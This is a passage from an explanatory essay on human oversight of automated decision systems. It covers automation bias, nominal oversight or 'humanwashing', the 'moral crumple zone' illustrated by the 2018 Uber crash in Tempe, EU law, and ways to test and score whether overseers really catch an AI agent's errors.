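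Another gap is that a provider can sometimes exempt a system from the high-risk category by judging for itself that the system only supports a human assessment. But automation bias is most relevant when a person makes the final decision with a machine's advice, so the exemption may exclude some of the systems that need Article 14 most.

### The case against nominal oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that policies that rely on people to correct an algorithm's errors and biases create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm that follows. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably make these corrections.

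Someone who oversees a system in name only can make things worse. Suppose a hospital wouldn't let the agent order medical devices unsupervised, but agrees once a storekeeper has to approve each order. If the storekeeper catches only 5% of the agent's errors, the other 95% get through. Without the storekeeper, the hospital would have avoided those errors, because it would have kept its old method of ordering.

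Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They recommend asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop how that person affects decisions, and what the evidence is. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were gains in creative tasks. Combinations also did worse when the AI was better than the person, so an overseer who improves decisions now could make them worse once the AI improves.

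But that comparison sets a high standard. If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 87%, the combination is worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A hospital might accept a few more needless cancellations if its storekeeper reliably stopped the rare order that could injure a patient. The review is strong evidence against assuming that adding a human improves decisions, but it doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere.

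### The moral crumple zone

The overseer may also take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

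A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates the problem. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also Uber's poor safety management, including its failure to deal with complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

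The driver was at fault, but Uber had far more power to prevent the crash. It chose how many people sat in the car, how it monitored them and whether the car braked automatically. Uber had months to make these choices and the driver had a few seconds to act, but the criminal case dealt only with the driver.

The hospital could create a crumple zone just by putting the storekeeper's name on every order. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The storekeeper would answer for ignoring a clear warning, the purchasing manager for the workload and the agent's limits, and the software supplier for a warning that didn't appear.

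### Testing whether oversight works

Critics and defenders of human oversight can agree that there should be evidence it works. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review. This would move the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution.

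European data protection law offers some defence against overseers who are in charge in name only. Some of its protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. But in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a decision can count as automated if a computer's score was decisive, even if an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise.

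Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme by experiment could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias. They doubt that European lawmakers would require this for every high-risk system, because it would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist based on it.

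A fairly simple experiment could test how well the storekeeper oversees the supplies agent. The hospital would insert wrong orders among the real ones, block them from reaching the supplier, and count how many the storekeeper cancels during a normal shift. It would also have to count the correct orders the storekeeper cancels, since a storekeeper who cancelled everything would catch every error.

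If the storekeeper catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If there were 60 and the storekeeper caught them all, that limit would fall to about 5%. The storekeeper may also be more careful than usual after hearing about the test, so it would be better to spread the errors over several months.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss software that selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for job interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below an 80% limit that the provider might have set for fairness. An overseer may still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the numbers equal. European discrimination law also needn't follow the provider's limit. An experiment can measure whether overseers notice the gap, but it can't determine whether they judge it correctly.

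### Measuring human authority

Another proposal is to measure the conditions for oversight directly. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, presents a Human Authority Index with 14 questions worth 100 points in total. They fall into four groups of 25 points:

| Group | What it covers | Example of a question, in plainer words |
|---|---|---|
| Decision clarity | Who may decide, override and escalate | Can a person really override the system, and has anybody tested this? (8 points) |
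| Cognitive sustainability | Skills and mental workload | Could operators step in effectively now if the system failed? (10 points) |
| Psychosocial safety | Influence, purpose and freedom from unfair blame | Do operators' decisions have real consequences? (7 points) |
| Work design | Whether the organisation planned the human role | Has it explicitly assigned decisions that need human judgement to people? (10 points) |

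These questions reveal problems that a test of the screen would miss, such as a supervisor who knows an order is wrong but is afraid to cancel it. They could also help protect people from becoming crumple zones, because a low score would be evidence, recorded before an accident, that the operator lacked real authority.

Adding the points together is risky, though. A system that nobody can override would lose all 8 points for the question about overrides but could still score 92 out of 100. Chirgwin lets organisations adjust the weights, but a minimum score on each essential question would be safer, since good training can't make up for a missing override.

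Chirgwin acknowledges that nobody has validated the index yet. The paper's comparison of two versions of a mine's control room is only an illustration, so the 34% rise in near-miss reports in the better version isn't evidence that the index works. A test could score a group of hospitals and check whether those with higher scores catch more planted errors.
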